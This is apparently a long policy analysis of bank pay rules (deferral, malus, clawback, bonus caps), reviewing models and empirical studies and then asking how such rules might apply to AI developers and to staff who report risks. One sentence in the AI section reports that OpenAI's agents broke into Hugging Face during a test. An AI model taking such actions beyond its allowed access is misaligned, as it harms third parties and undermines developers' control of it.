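B is what the bonus is worth to her today, and T is the date she receives it. I(T) measures how much a little more effort raises the bank's chance of surviving to that date, as a proportion of that chance. c′ is the burden of that extra effort on her. Shareholders who want more effort can raise B, set a later T, or both.

A minimum deferral period makes some of these contracts more expensive, an effect Hoffmann and colleagues compare to a tax. Shareholders will ask for more effort only if the rule raises the cost of contracts for low effort by more than it raises the cost of contracts for high effort.

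### A manager with a good outside option

This example uses invented numbers, not the paper's. A manager's outside option is worth £1 million, and her personal cost of being careful is small enough to leave out of the total. She discounts future pay by 10% a year more than the shareholders do. The bank's chance of failing is the same every year, so I(T) grows in proportion to T. The value of her bonus in millions of pounds, multiplied by the years of deferral, must equal 2 to get moderate care from her and 4 to get high care.

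Without a rule, shareholders can get moderate care from the banker by promising her a bonus that is paid after two years if the bank survives. She values delayed pay less, so a bonus worth £1 million to her costs them £1.221 million. To get high care, they have to delay the bonus by four years, and keeping it worth £1 million to her then costs £1.492 million.

Now a regulator requires at least four years of deferral. Survival for four years is a stricter test, so a bonus worth £0.5 million is enough to motivate moderate care. But she would turn down a package worth only that much, so shareholders add £0.5 million of salary. The total cost of moderate care rises to £1.246 million. The contract for high care already met the rule, so its cost does not change.

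| Minimum deferral | Cost of moderate care | Cost of high care | Extra cost of high care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1.221 million | £1.492 million | £0.270 million |
| Four years | £1.246 million | £1.492 million | £0.246 million |
| Eight years | £1.306 million | £1.613 million | £0.306 million |

If high care is worth an extra £260,000 to shareholders, they choose moderate care when there is no rule, high care under the four-year rule, and moderate care again under the eight-year rule. If high care is worth an extra £290,000 to them, they pay for it even without a rule, and the eight-year rule makes the bank riskier.

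The four-year rule helps because the manager's outside option fixes what the package must be worth. Shareholders can then get more care only by paying later, so the rule raises the cost of the contracts that pay early and induce less care. Under the eight-year rule, both contracts have to change. The bonus needed for high care is twice as large as the one needed for moderate care, so it costs more to delay. Hoffmann and colleagues show that this second effect always outweighs the first if the deferral period is long enough, whatever the manager's outside option.

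For a given level of care, both rules also raise the bank's pay bill or leave it unchanged. Sakalauskaite and Harris, in *How does remuneration regulation affect bankers' pay?*, found some evidence that total pay was higher under deferral at six large UK banks.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an early payment date is not a sign of recklessness in this model. If the manager's outside option were worth £2 million, shareholders would have to offer her a package worth that much anyway, and could get her to take moderate care by deferring it for just one year.

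### A manager with a poor outside option

When a manager has no good alternative, shareholders can choose the size and date of her bonus without worrying that she will refuse. In the example, they then pay least by deferring the bonus for ten years, whether they want moderate or high care. The bonus would be worth £0.2 million to her for moderate care and £0.4 million for high care.

A shorter minimum would make no difference to this bank. A 15-year minimum would add about £54,000 to the cost of moderate care and £108,000 to the cost of high care, so shareholders would have more reason to accept moderate care. This manager would not be more careful under a minimum period of any length.

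That result depends on whether each year of survival is equally informative. In other cases that Hoffmann and colleagues analyze, moderate deferral increases effort if later years reveal more about it than earlier years do, and reduces effort if they reveal less. A regulator would therefore need to know how quickly a particular kind of mistake comes to light, which will differ between a trader and a mortgage lender.

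The regulator would also have to know who has good alternative jobs. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that traders can often move to hedge funds, which the bank rules do not cover, while other bankers may only have offers from banks under the same rules. Deferral makes those banks' offers less attractive too. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* that limits on incentive pay benefit banks by reducing competition for staff. A single deferral period for everyone is therefore likely to backfire for some people.

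### When clawback adds something

Hoffmann and colleagues use "clawback" to mean what British rules call malus, the cancellation of unpaid bonuses. In their model, requiring banks to cancel bonuses after a failure changes nothing, because shareholders already pay the bonus only if the bank survives.

But the manager keeps her salary whatever happens. Shareholders comply with the eight-year rule on bonuses by paying her a smaller bonus, and in the example, salary then makes up three-quarters of the package for moderate care.

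A regulator could close this gap by extending clawback to salary. Under a four-year rule, the whole £1 million would be at risk for four years, which is what high care requires. Shareholders could no longer design a package that led to only moderate care, because any package she would accept would give her a reason to be more careful than that. Hoffmann and colleagues find that clawback on all pay adds most when the manager has a good outside option and the bank has so little capital that shareholders want far more risk than society does.

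Few employees would want to earn their ordinary salary twice, and the regulator would still have to choose the right period. Hoffmann and colleagues would start with capital requirements instead. Shareholders who have to put more of their own money into a bank lose more if it fails, so they have their own reason to pay for careful managers.

### How shareholders can undo clawback

Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2016), in *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, study a bank executive who chooses between a safe project and a risky one. Investors see which project she chose and how risky it is, but not the one she rejected. Her pay depends on the bank's market value right after she chooses, before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

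Suppose a bank can choose between two projects. The risky one would make the bank worth 100 and has a 10% chance of bankrupting it, while the safe one would make it worth 95. Shareholders prefer the risky project. But some of that project's value comes from cheap loans that creditors offer because they expect the bank to be rescued, so in this example the regulator wants the executive to choose it only if it adds more than 10.

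Suppose her bonus is £10,000 for each point of market value. She would get £1 million for the risky project and £950,000 for the safe one, so she chooses the risky one, as shareholders want. If the bank must take back the whole bonus when it fails, the risky project is worth only £900,000 to her on average, so she chooses the safe one, as the regulator intended.

Shareholders can respond by making her bonus rise more steeply with the bank's value. If the bonus is proportional to the cube of that value, and still £1 million when the value is 100, the safe project pays her £857,000. The risky project is worth £900,000 to her even after clawback, so she takes it. Shareholders can then scale down the whole bonus plan so that it costs them no more than before.

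A bank can do this without a cubic formula. As Tanaka and Thanassoulis explain, it can pay nothing for mediocre results and a lot for strong ones. A bonus that starts only when the bank's value reaches 98 would pay the executive nothing for the safe project. Stock options have a similar effect, as does promoting people with extraordinary earnings or dismissing executives who miss demanding targets. A cap on bonuses does not stop this, because the bank can set a very high target for the maximum bonus.

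Even if shareholders leave the bonus plan alone, clawback does not always lead the executive to choose the project the regulator wants. If the risky project would make the bank worth 195 and the safe one would make it worth 180, the regulator wants the risky one because it adds 15. The executive rejects it because she would receive £1.755 million on average, compared with a certain £1.8 million from the safe project. She has more pay at stake when the bank is worth more, so clawback makes her too cautious about valuable projects.

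Thanassoulis and Tanaka propose limiting how steeply pay can rise with the bank's value. In the example, pay could increase by at most about 11% for any ten-point rise in the bank's value, just enough to make up for a 10% chance of clawback. The right limit depends on the bank's debts, its chance of failure, the chance of a rescue and the executive's patience. A regulator would also need to see the whole pay plan, including unwritten promises of promotion.

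### Why deferral alone leaves the executive on the shareholders' side

Suppose the bank pays her in shares instead and makes her hold them until the outcome is known. The shares' current price reflects the 10% chance of failure. Shares worth £1 million today will be worth about £1.11 million if the risky project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they are still worth £1 million on average. The safe project gives her £950,000, so she takes the risky one, just as she would if she could sell immediately.

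Deferred shares only make a bank executive wait for the same gains and losses as the other shareholders, who are happy with the risk. Clawback of a cash bonus makes her bear the chance of failure twice, because that chance lowers the market value that determines her bonus and she could then lose the bonus if the bank fails. Deferred cash that the bank cancels on failure would have the same effect as clawback.

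This argument assumes that the executive does not mind risk in itself. An executive with most of her wealth in deferred shares might choose the safe project to protect it. The argument also assumes that investors understand the project as soon as she announces it. If they overlook a danger that emerges two years later, she profits from their mistake if she can sell immediately, but not if she has to hold her shares. Deferral is more useful against that kind of short-termism than against risks that shareholders knowingly accept.

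### A simulation of 85 US banks

*Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016) estimates the effects of deferral and bonus caps. It uses data on chief executives' pay and the accounts of 85 US banks from just before the financial crisis to simulate what each chief executive would have done under different rules.

In their model, a chief executive receives a fixed share of the bank's profit as a bonus, and no bonus if the bank makes a loss. Suppose the share is 10%. A safe strategy earns $10 million every year. A risky strategy is equally likely to earn $30 million or lose $10 million each year, so its average profit is the same. The table shows the average bonus over two years.

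| Bonus plan | Safe strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Annual bonus | $2 million | $3 million |
| One bonus on two years' combined profit | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Annual bonus with a cap of $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Combining the two years reduces the reward for risk, because a loss in one year can cancel a profit in the other. But the risky strategy still pays more, since the chief executive shares in large profits and never pays for losses. The cap makes her prefer the safer strategy, because it removes the reward for a very good year but she could still have a year with no bonus.

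Jokivuolle and colleagues found no reduction in risk when they lengthened the bonus period from one year to two or five. Capping bonuses at one year's salary, as the EU normally does, reduced the volatility of bank earnings by 13% on average. The average reduction ranged from about 8% to 20%, depending on how they modelled the cost of changing a bank's risk. Some banks did not change their risk, and others eliminated it.

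The ten riskiest banks barely responded to the cap, but this result depends heavily on an assumption about how hard it is to reduce risk. Jokivuolle and colleagues could not observe how hard it was for a chief executive to change her bank's risk, so they assumed that each bank was already at the level its chief executive preferred in 2006. If her bonus gave her a strong reason to add risk and she had not done so, they inferred that adding risk was hard, and they assumed that reducing it was equally hard. When they assumed instead that reducing risk was not hard at all, the cap had a strong effect at most of the riskiest banks, although deferral still had none.

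Deferral could reduce risk in the simulation if chief executives disliked risk and could cut it at low cost. Deferral again had no effect at the higher costs that Jokivuolle and colleagues considered realistic.

The simulation also modelled deferral as a longer period for calculating the bonus, which leaves out malus, a bank's power to cancel a bonus it has already awarded. It is therefore poor evidence against malus.

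The banks in the simulation also do not redesign their bonus plans to restore risk-taking, which is the response that Tanaka and Thanassoulis describe. Jokivuolle and colleagues tested what would happen if banks raised salaries to compensate for the cap, and the average fall in risk was slightly larger. If the bank in the table paid a $1 million bonus only in years with profits above $25 million, the safe strategy would earn the chief executive nothing and the risky one would earn her $1 million on average over two years, so she would choose the risky strategy even with the cap in place.

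The cap also did little to limit rare, severe losses, which are the most likely to ruin a bank. Its effect was negligible when chief executives could change only the size of such losses, with the average and volatility of earnings held constant.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a bonus cap increases risk. The manager earns the bonus by keeping the bank from failing, so a cap limits the reward for being careful. In Jokivuolle and colleagues' model, the chief executive earns the bonus from high profits, so a cap limits the reward for gambling. A regulator would need to know which kind of bonus a bank pays before deciding whether to cap it.

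### The employee who sees a risk

The manager in Hoffmann and colleagues' model controls the risk herself, as do the executives in the other two models. None of the models includes an employee who notices a risk that someone else controls and has to decide whether to report it.

Suppose a risk analyst at a bank has £1 million of deferred pay, which she will lose if the bank fails or dismisses her. She believes the bank has a 6% chance of failing before she is paid, and that reporting a dangerous trade would cut this to 2%. But she thinks reporting carries a 20% chance of dismissal. Her chance of receiving the money is therefore 94% if she stays silent and 78.4% (80% of 98%) if she reports, so reporting costs her £156,000 on average.

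Her deferred pay gives her a reason to care whether the bank survives. But increasing it to £4 million would raise the expected cost of reporting to £624,000, because dismissal and the bank's failure would each cost her four times as much. More deferred pay makes reporting financially worthwhile only if reporting raises her chance of dismissal by less than about 4 percentage points.

Her silence could also let the person who took the risk keep his bonus. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the bank's failure provides the evidence of carelessness, and other employees cannot change how quickly it arrives. In a real bank, a colleague can reveal it sooner. Suppose a hidden loss would emerge after two years if the analyst reported it and after six if she did not, and the trader responsible receives the last of his bonus after four. If she stays quiet to protect her own deferred pay, he will have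 been paid in full two years before the bank discovers the loss.

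## What bank pay rules changed in practice

The bank pay rules clearly changed how banks pay senior staff. It is harder to tell whether they made banks safer, because governments also raised capital requirements and tightened supervision after the crisis. A bank that took less risk in 2012 may have done so for any of these reasons.

Researchers usually compare banks or bankers that a rule covered with others that it did not. If a measure of risk rises by 10% at banks outside the rule and by 6% at banks under it, they estimate that the rule reduced the rise by four percentage points. That estimate is right only if the measure would have changed equally in both groups without the rule.

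### Risk at UK banks after 2010

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined the Remuneration Code that the UK introduced in 2010. They measured how much each firm added to systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system, and how exposed each firm was to it. Both measures rose after 2010 at UK banks and at other UK firms, but less at the banks.

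An earlier version of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016). It also used data on chief executives of EU and US banks of similar size. In that version, Kleymenova and Tuna reported that UK banks had reduced their risk. The published version makes a weaker claim, that risk rose more slowly at banks than elsewhere.

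The slower rise fits what regulators wanted, but the pay code may not have caused it. Several UK banks had nearly collapsed in 2008, so they had more room to recover than supermarket chains did. New capital rules also applied to banks and not to supermarkets. Comparing UK banks with foreign banks helps with both problems, although EU banks came under similar deferral rules from 2011.

Shareholders seem to have welcomed the code. Chicago Booth Review reported that the share prices of affected UK firms rose 5% in the three days around the code's announcement, whereas EU bonus cap rules were followed by a 2% fall at the firms they covered. The rise is consistent with the Financial Stability Forum's view that banks were reluctant to defer pay unless their rivals did too, for fear of losing staff to them. Investors may also have expected a stricter code.

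### What chief executives were paid for

*How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation* (Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the international principles of 2009 changed what chief executives were rewarded for. It used data on 173 large banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014. About three-quarters of the banks were in countries that put the principles into effect in 2011, and the rest formed the comparison group.

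A chief executive's variable pay is everything except fixed salary. Before 2011, its share of total pay tended to rise with return on equity, a bank's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' money. The table shows how many percentage points that share rose or fell at commercial banks when return on equity was ten percentage points higher for two years in a row.

| Commercial banks | Before the principles | After | Change |
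|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the principles | +6.7 | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Not covered | +3.4 | −4.7 | −8.1 |

Pay at banks covered by the principles became less sensitive to short-term profit, as regulators had intended. But the estimated fall in sensitivity was larger at banks the principles did not cover. The estimates for the uncovered banks are imprecise, and Cerasi and colleagues suggest that these banks may have copied the ones that had to change. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think the principles caused the fall.

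The evidence on risk is better. After 2011, chief executives at covered banks received a smaller proportion of their pay as variable pay when their bank's share price was more volatile. This link grew stronger at commercial banks and especially at investment banks, but did not change significantly in the comparison group. The changes were concentrated in banks that had no chief risk officer on the board beforehand, which probably had the most to fix.

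A test using 2008 as a false starting date found no similar change, so the crisis alone is a less likely explanation. But the study measures pay, so it doesn't show whether chief executives make their banks less risky when risk reduces their bonuses more.

### The bonus cap and bank risk

*Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), the most detailed study of the EU bonus cap, found no reduction in risk at the banks the cap affected.

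A 2020 draft included in Wagner's *How Labor Market Frictions Matter for Financial Decision Making* (2021) covers every executive director at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. The researchers compared executives whose 2013 contracts allowed a bonus above the new limit, and their banks, with executives whose contracts already complied. They also tried top executives of large US banks as a comparison group, since the cap did not apply in the US.

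Several measures of risk rose at the affected banks, including credit risk and how strongly their shares moved with the market. Some measures of systemic risk rose too. Returns did not change significantly.

One explanation is that higher salaries made executives less afraid of a bad year. For example, a hypothetical executive has a salary of €1 million and a maximum bonus of €3 million, and expects to receive half the maximum, so her expected pay is €2.5 million. To comply with a cap of twice her salary without changing her expected pay, the bank can pay her a salary of €1.25 million and a maximum bonus of €2.5 million. This raises her pay in the worst year by €250,000 and lowers it in the best year by the same amount.

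Colonnello and colleagues describe their evidence as only suggestive. Executives with very high bonus limits tended to work for large international banks, which differ from other banks in ways that are hard to measure. The findings also changed between versions. In an early draft, *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (2018), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner reported that affected banks moved less closely with the rest of the banking system after the cap, which would mean less systemic risk. By 2020 they reported increases on some measures of systemic risk. The finding that has lasted is that risk did not clearly fall overall.

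De Angelis and colleagues found no significant increase in risk at UK banks after the UK abolished its bonus cap in October 2023. Yerramilli (2025), presenting this research, argued that it avoids the overlapping reforms that complicated studies of the cap's introduction. But they published their summary only two years after the cap ended, and the PRA's analysis suggests that most bad decisions take longer than that to come to light.

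These studies measure risk at whole banks. According to Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), no empirical paper had clearly identified how the cap affected risk-taking by individual material risk-takers, because the data were too limited.

### A laboratory test of caps and malus

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that measured individual choices directly. Participants chose among low-, medium- and high-risk assets. They first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then acted as investment managers at an imaginary bank and could earn real cash bonuses.

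The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three bonus plans:

- A proportional bonus paid a share of any positive return.
- A capped bonus worked the same way up to a maximum.
- A malus bonus paid the same share, but only if the investment did not fail in the next period.

Participants on the proportional bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance, and they chose high-risk assets more often than participants on the other two plans. In a later round, everyone had to reach a high target return to get any bonus. Risk-taking then rose in all three groups, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

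An example with invented numbers shows why. A safe asset always gains £40. A risky asset is equally likely to gain £120 or lose £80, so on average it gains only £20. The bonus is 10% of any gain, the cap is £5, and a successful risky investment has a 40% chance of failing in the next period. The target is a gain of £60.

| Bonus plan | Safe asset, no target | Risky asset, no target | Safe asset, with target | Risky asset, with target |
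|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £4 | £6 | 0 | £6 |
| Capped | £4 | £2.50 | 0 | £2.50 |
| Malus | £4 | £3.60 | 0 | £3.60 |

The cap and malus each make the safe asset pay better on average when there is no target. With a target, only the risky asset can earn a bonus, so it pays better under every plan. Thanassoulis and Tanaka predicted this way around the rules.

The cap also seems to have made some people less diligent. Participants could do arithmetic problems to reveal more investment options. Nearly 20% of the capped group attempted none, compared with 9% of the proportional group and 7% of the malus group. At a bank, a manager who looks at fewer options may choose a worse and riskier project.

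In a second experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people took more risk when bonuses depended on doing better than other participants, and that the cap and malus then restrained them much less. People took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

The second experiment used university students, according to a news story by Huw Jones. Students can show whether people understand a bonus formula and respond to it, and bankers probably respond at least as readily. But students are a poor guide to how large bankers' response would be, because bankers have chosen a job that involves taking risks, they have far more money at stake, and a bad investment can end their careers.

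Malus was also automatic in the first experiment. At a bank, a committee has to decide whether to cut someone's pay, and a banker may doubt that it will. Neither experiment tested clawback, since nobody had to return money they had already received.

### Higher fixed pay

In *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union*, Murphy (2013) predicted that the cap would raise salaries, increase risk-taking and drive away good investment bankers. A financial industry association had sponsored an earlier version of the paper. Higher salaries are now the best-supported unintended effect of the cap. Colonnello and colleagues found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to make up for smaller bonuses.

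Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, found the same pattern further down the hierarchy. They used confidential data on material risk-takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. They compared people whose bonuses were close to the limit, which was twice fixed pay at most of these banks, with colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175% of fixed pay.

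In the following year, fixed pay rose by about 5 percentage points more for those near the limit than for others, and their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly. Banks mostly raised fixed pay through role-based allowances, which are payments attached to a particular job, rather than through higher salaries.

People near the cap had average fixed pay of about £499,000, so an extra 5% was worth about £25,000, which the bank could not defer or recover. Only about 4% of the sample was near the cap in a given year. If that share held for all of the roughly 4,900 material risk-takers at these banks, the shift came to roughly £5 million a year, which is small for six large banks. But the data start in 2014, so they miss much of the adjustment banks made when the cap took effect.

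Higher fixed pay also makes it harder for a bank to cut costs in a bad year. The GlobalCapital article *Europe's bonus cap has weakened the banks* gives the example of Deutsche Bank, which dropped bonuses for its top management but planned to increase fixed pay for most staff from 2016.

This evidence concerns the cap on bonuses. A rule that only defers bonuses gives banks less reason to raise salaries, and Sakalauskaite and Harris found no sign that longer deferral shifted pay from bonuses to salaries.

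### The price of longer deferral

Longer deferral may have raised total pay. In 2016 the UK extended the minimum deferral period from three years to five for some senior staff and to seven for the most senior, and left it at three for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared these groups from 2014 to 2017. Their 2016 sample included 607 people whose deferral period had lengthened and 1,121 whose had not.

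Total pay rose about 3% more for those with longer deferral, or roughly £30,000 for someone on the group's average pay of £963,000 in 2015. Compensation for the longer wait would account for only part of this. At a discount rate of 4%, spreading payments over five years instead of three lowers the value of deferred pay by about 3.5%. Around half of each bonus was deferred, and bonuses were about half of total pay, so the loss was less than 1% of total pay. The rest of the increase might be compensation for a greater risk of losing the money.

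Deferral may not have caused the rise. The people affected were more senior, and some may have been promoted in the same year. Those moved to seven years had the longest wait but no significant extra rise in the main comparison, although Sakalauskaite and Harris think this is partly because of how they limited extreme values. Among people who started on three-year deferral, the extra rise for those moved to five years was small and not statistically significant.

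Banks also cut voluntary deferral. The affected staff had 4.7% of their bonuses deferred beyond the legal minimum before the change, and 2.2% in 2016. On a £500,000 bonus, that means £12,500 less at risk of malus, though the rest of the deferred pay was at risk for longer. The share rose to 3.3% in 2017, so part of the cut may have been temporary.

### Weaker links between deferred pay and performance

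The evidence that deferral weakened the link between pay and performance is thin and comes mainly from *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, a draft by Kleymenova and Tuna (2016). The draft reported that deferred bonuses at UK banks had become less sensitive to performance, but the abstract of the published paper does not repeat this finding.

A weaker link between pay and annual profit could also mean that the rules worked. If a bank stops paying its chief executive for one good year and starts paying her for avoiding losses over five years, her pay will follow annual profit less closely, which was the aim of the 2009 principles. But the link would weaken too if she received her deferred pay regardless of the bank's results, and that would be a failure. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how often banks cut deferred pay after bad results.

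The link between executives' pay and performance seems to have survived the bonus cap. The 2020 draft in Wagner found no significant change in how strongly actual pay responded to performance, and banks kept the same performance measures.

### Why some people leave and others stay

Three of the studies examined whether pay rules made chief executives leave, and they reached different answers.

| Study | Rule | Compared with | Departures of chief executives |
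|---|---|---|---|
| Kleymenova and Tuna | UK code of 2010 | Other UK firms | More unforced departures |
| Cerasi and colleagues | 2009 principles | Banks in other countries | No clear effect |
| Colonnello and colleagues | EU bonus cap | Executives whose contracts already complied | More, mainly at poorly performing banks |

The evidence for more departures is therefore moderate for the UK code and does not extend to every country with similar rules. The departures may also have had different causes. In an unforced departure, the board does not appear to have pushed the chief executive out. Under the bonus cap, it seems more that boards dismissed chief executives who had done badly. This may be because boards that pay more in salary have less bonus to withhold, so dismissal becomes their main way to punish failure.

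A later version of *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* reports that higher fixed pay was enough to keep the vast majority of executives below the chief executive, and most executives at banks that were doing well. The 2020 draft also found that skilled and experienced executives were no more likely to leave than others, contrary to Murphy's warning about losing talent.

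Deferral should make some people less likely to resign, because they would lose their unvested pay. Suppose a new rule makes a bank defer £300,000 of a trader's bonus every year and pay it in three equal yearly instalments. Just after her first deferred award, she has £300,000 unvested. This rises to £500,000 after the second award and £600,000 after the third, and it returns to £600,000 after every later award.

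A hedge fund offers her a job that would pay £360,000 more over the next three years but would not replace what she would lose by leaving. Before the rule, she would have accepted. Just after the first award, she would still accept, because leaving would make her £60,000 better off. After the second award, leaving would cost her £140,000 overall, so she would stay.

If a bank's chief executive is close to retirement and his contract lets him keep his deferred pay when he retires, his unvested pay gives him no reason to stay. He may retire a year or two early if the new rules make his job less attractive. Departures would then rise among chief executives and fall among traders at the same bank.

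The example also shows that early results may not last, because a rule could increase resignations in its first two years and reduce them later. The sample in the earlier version of Kleymenova and Tuna's paper ended in 2012, when bankers had received only a few awards under the code and had not yet built up the full amount of unvested pay.

None of these studies directly tested whether staff with large deferred sums resigned less often. Sakalauskaite and Harris had the most suitable pay data, but they could follow individuals only by matching job titles, departments and similar details. They also kept only people with at least three years of records, which would have excluded many who left early. Deferral plausibly keeps staff in their jobs, but these studies do not show how strong the effect is.

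### When a new employer replaces the bonus

If the hedge fund agreed to replace the trader's £500,000, she would leave after all and gain the full £360,000. Replacement therefore undoes the effect of deferral on resignations. It can also undo malus, because a banker who expects a new employer to replace her deferred pay has less reason to worry that her old bank will cancel it after she leaves.

UK rules keep replacement awards open to malus and clawback, which suggests that banks replace bonuses that new hires lost by leaving their previous employers. The rules do not show how common this is or how much of the lost pay the new employers cover.

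The pay studies reveal little more about whether banks replace the bonuses that new hires give up. Cerasi and colleagues note that a new chief executive may receive a large payment on joining to make up for bonuses lost at the old bank. Yet they found that variable pay was a smaller share of total pay for newly appointed chief executives on average, perhaps because they had no past results at the new bank to reward. Sakalauskaite and Harris excluded people from their bonus cap study in the year they joined or left a bank, which is when any replacement payment would appear.

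At banks, as at AI developers, star employees are probably more likely than other staff to have a new employer replace the deferred pay they lose by leaving. If so, deferral would make it harder for a compliance officer to leave than for the trader she is supposed to watch.

### Whether bank staff reported more problems

The studies described here measured pay, departures and risk. None measured whether deferral, malus or clawback changed how often bank staff reported problems. Participants in the two Bank of England experiments chose investments and had no colleague's misconduct to report. The 2025 research on the end of the UK bonus cap concerns bank risk, shareholder value and the market for bankers.

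Even if the pay code made systemic risk rise less at UK banks, that would not show that staff reported dangerous trades earlier. Executives might instead have made fewer of those trades, while the staff below them spoke up no more than before, or even less. The closest direct evidence still comes from the experiments on stock options and restricted stock, in which people said what they would do in a hypothetical case.

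The UK's 2016 change would have allowed a better test. Some senior staff moved to five-year deferral while colleagues at the same bank stayed on three years, and both groups came under the new whistleblowing rules that year. A researcher could compare how often each group reported problems before and after the change. Staff who moved to seven years would be less useful to study, because they came under the Senior Managers Regime at the same time.

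A study would need to compare the share of known problems that staff reported, because longer deferral might also reduce the number of problems. Suppose auditors later identified 200 problems that staff in each group had known about. If staff on three-year deferral had reported 80 and staff on five-year deferral had reported 60, the reporting rates would be 40% and 30%. If the two rates had been equal before 2016, the gap would suggest that longer deferral had made staff less likely to report problems.

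Anonymous reports would be hard to include, because the bank would not know the reporter's deferral period. A confidential staff survey could avoid that problem by asking people how much unvested pay they had, whether they had seen something wrong in the past year, and whether they had told anyone. A survey that asked only whether staff felt safe speaking up could not separate the effect of deferred pay from the effect of a bad manager.

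The UK adopted shorter deferral periods in October 2025, which gives researchers another chance to study the question. But the change affects senior managers most, and they receive reports more often than they make them.

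## Applying bank pay rules to AI developers

Bank pay rules suit an industry in which losses appear in the accounts, usually within a few years, and records show who caused them. The bank normally survives long enough to cancel deferred pay, and a regulator can check its decision. AI developers differ from banks on all these points, although some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

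### Harm, blame and supervision

Auditors can check the size of a bank's trading loss, but most of the harm from an AI model would fall on people outside the company. If criminals used a model to shut down a chain of hospitals, the damage might come to $2 billion while the developer lost only a few customers. A rule that cut pay after a bad financial year would not affect the developer's executives. It is easier to measure conduct, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and showed the board the results. Under California's SB 53, skipping a promised test can already break the law even if nobody gets hurt.

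The PRA could base its four-year deferral period on how long bankers' past mistakes took to surface. AI developers have no comparable history. Some failures appear at once, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Others could take years to appear, for example if someone stole a copy of a model and didn't use it until three years later.

Hundreds of people contribute to a model, so it would often be unfair to blame one of them for a flaw in it. It is easier to identify who decided to release the model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and the company can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the added risk small, the board and the Long-Term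 Benefit Trust must also approve it.

Malus also has less effect when deferred shares have already lost most of their value. An executive with $10 million of unvested shares would lose $9.5 million in an accident that cut the share price by 95%, leaving only $0.5 million for malus to cancel. If the accident mostly hurt outsiders and the price fell by 5%, malus could cancel $9.5 million. Malus therefore adds the most to an executive's losses when the share price barely falls, which is also when shareholders have the least reason to prevent the harm. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would care about deferred pay, so malus would have to deter people by punishing smaller failures first.

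| Condition | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Usually, as a loss in the accounts | Often not, but broken safety commitments are easier to identify |
| Harm appears before pay vests | Often: 70% of bad outcomes within four years | Unknown |
| Someone to hold responsible | Often a trader or manager | Executives for a release, rarely one person for a flaw |
| Pay keeps its value | Partly, since some is in cash | Mostly in shares, which could collapse |
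| A regulator supervises pay | Yes, in the UK and EU | No equivalent in the US |

The last row of the table may be the hardest to change. The PRA can examine how a bank cuts pay and can fine the bank. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but that law does not regulate pay. If a US developer cancelled an employee's equity, she would usually have to appeal to its directors or pay for a lawyer.

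The case for moderate deferral is in one respect stronger at AI developers than at banks. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it is most reliable for people with lucrative alternatives, which leading AI researchers clearly have. But that finding applies only to people who control a risk.

Hoffmann and colleagues would still regulate bank capital first, and compulsory insurance could serve a similar purpose for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at frontier developers probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety, and proposes that developers carry insurance against catastrophic risks. Insurers would insist on minimum safety measures, which would make reckless launches more expensive without giving managers new power over their staff's pay.

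### Pay for past work and pay for future work

A bank defers pay for work that an employee has already done. The British executive in the earlier example earns her bonus in 2026 and receives the last of it four years later. By contrast, an RSU that vests in month 30 is mostly pay for work done that month.

This makes ordinary RSUs a poor basis for malus. Suppose an executive with the earlier researcher's grant of 4,800 shares hides a failed test in month 6 and resigns in month 30, before anyone finds out. She loses her 1,800 unvested shares by resigning and keeps the 3,000 that have vested, worth $1.5 million at the original price. When the company discovers the failed test, she has no unvested shares left for it to cancel under malus.

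To copy the banks, an AI developer would have to withhold vested shares for several years or claw them back. Either would give it power over equity that staff had already earned. OpenAI used that kind of power in its exit terms to keep former employees quiet.

### Who a misconduct clause would cover

A developer could use a malus clause for "misconduct" against a manager who hid a failed test, but also against a tester who copied the results to show a regulator, because copying confidential files may be misconduct too. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. If their contracts had allowed clawback for misconduct, the company could have tried to take back their vested equity on the same grounds, whether or not its account was right.

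The cost formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. The senior colleague has $2 million of unvested equity and $3 million of vested equity. If no contract term punishes speech, she expects speaking up to cost her $0.45 million. Her employer then adds a clause that lets it cancel unvested equity and reclaim vested equity for misconduct. She thinks there is a 10% chance it would use the clause against her after she spoke.

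- Clawback would add an expected loss of $0.3 million, which is 10% of her vested equity.
- Malus would add $0.16 million, because it matters only in the 80% of cases where she keeps her job.

Her total expected cost roughly doubles, to $0.91 million. But she cannot release a model, so applying the clause to her does little to prevent reckless launches.

A clause that covered only executives would spare most staff this burden. Bank rules also cover staff below executive level. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the rules covered 1,746 people at Barclays, about 2% of its workforce. The same share of Anthropic's staff would be about 110 people.

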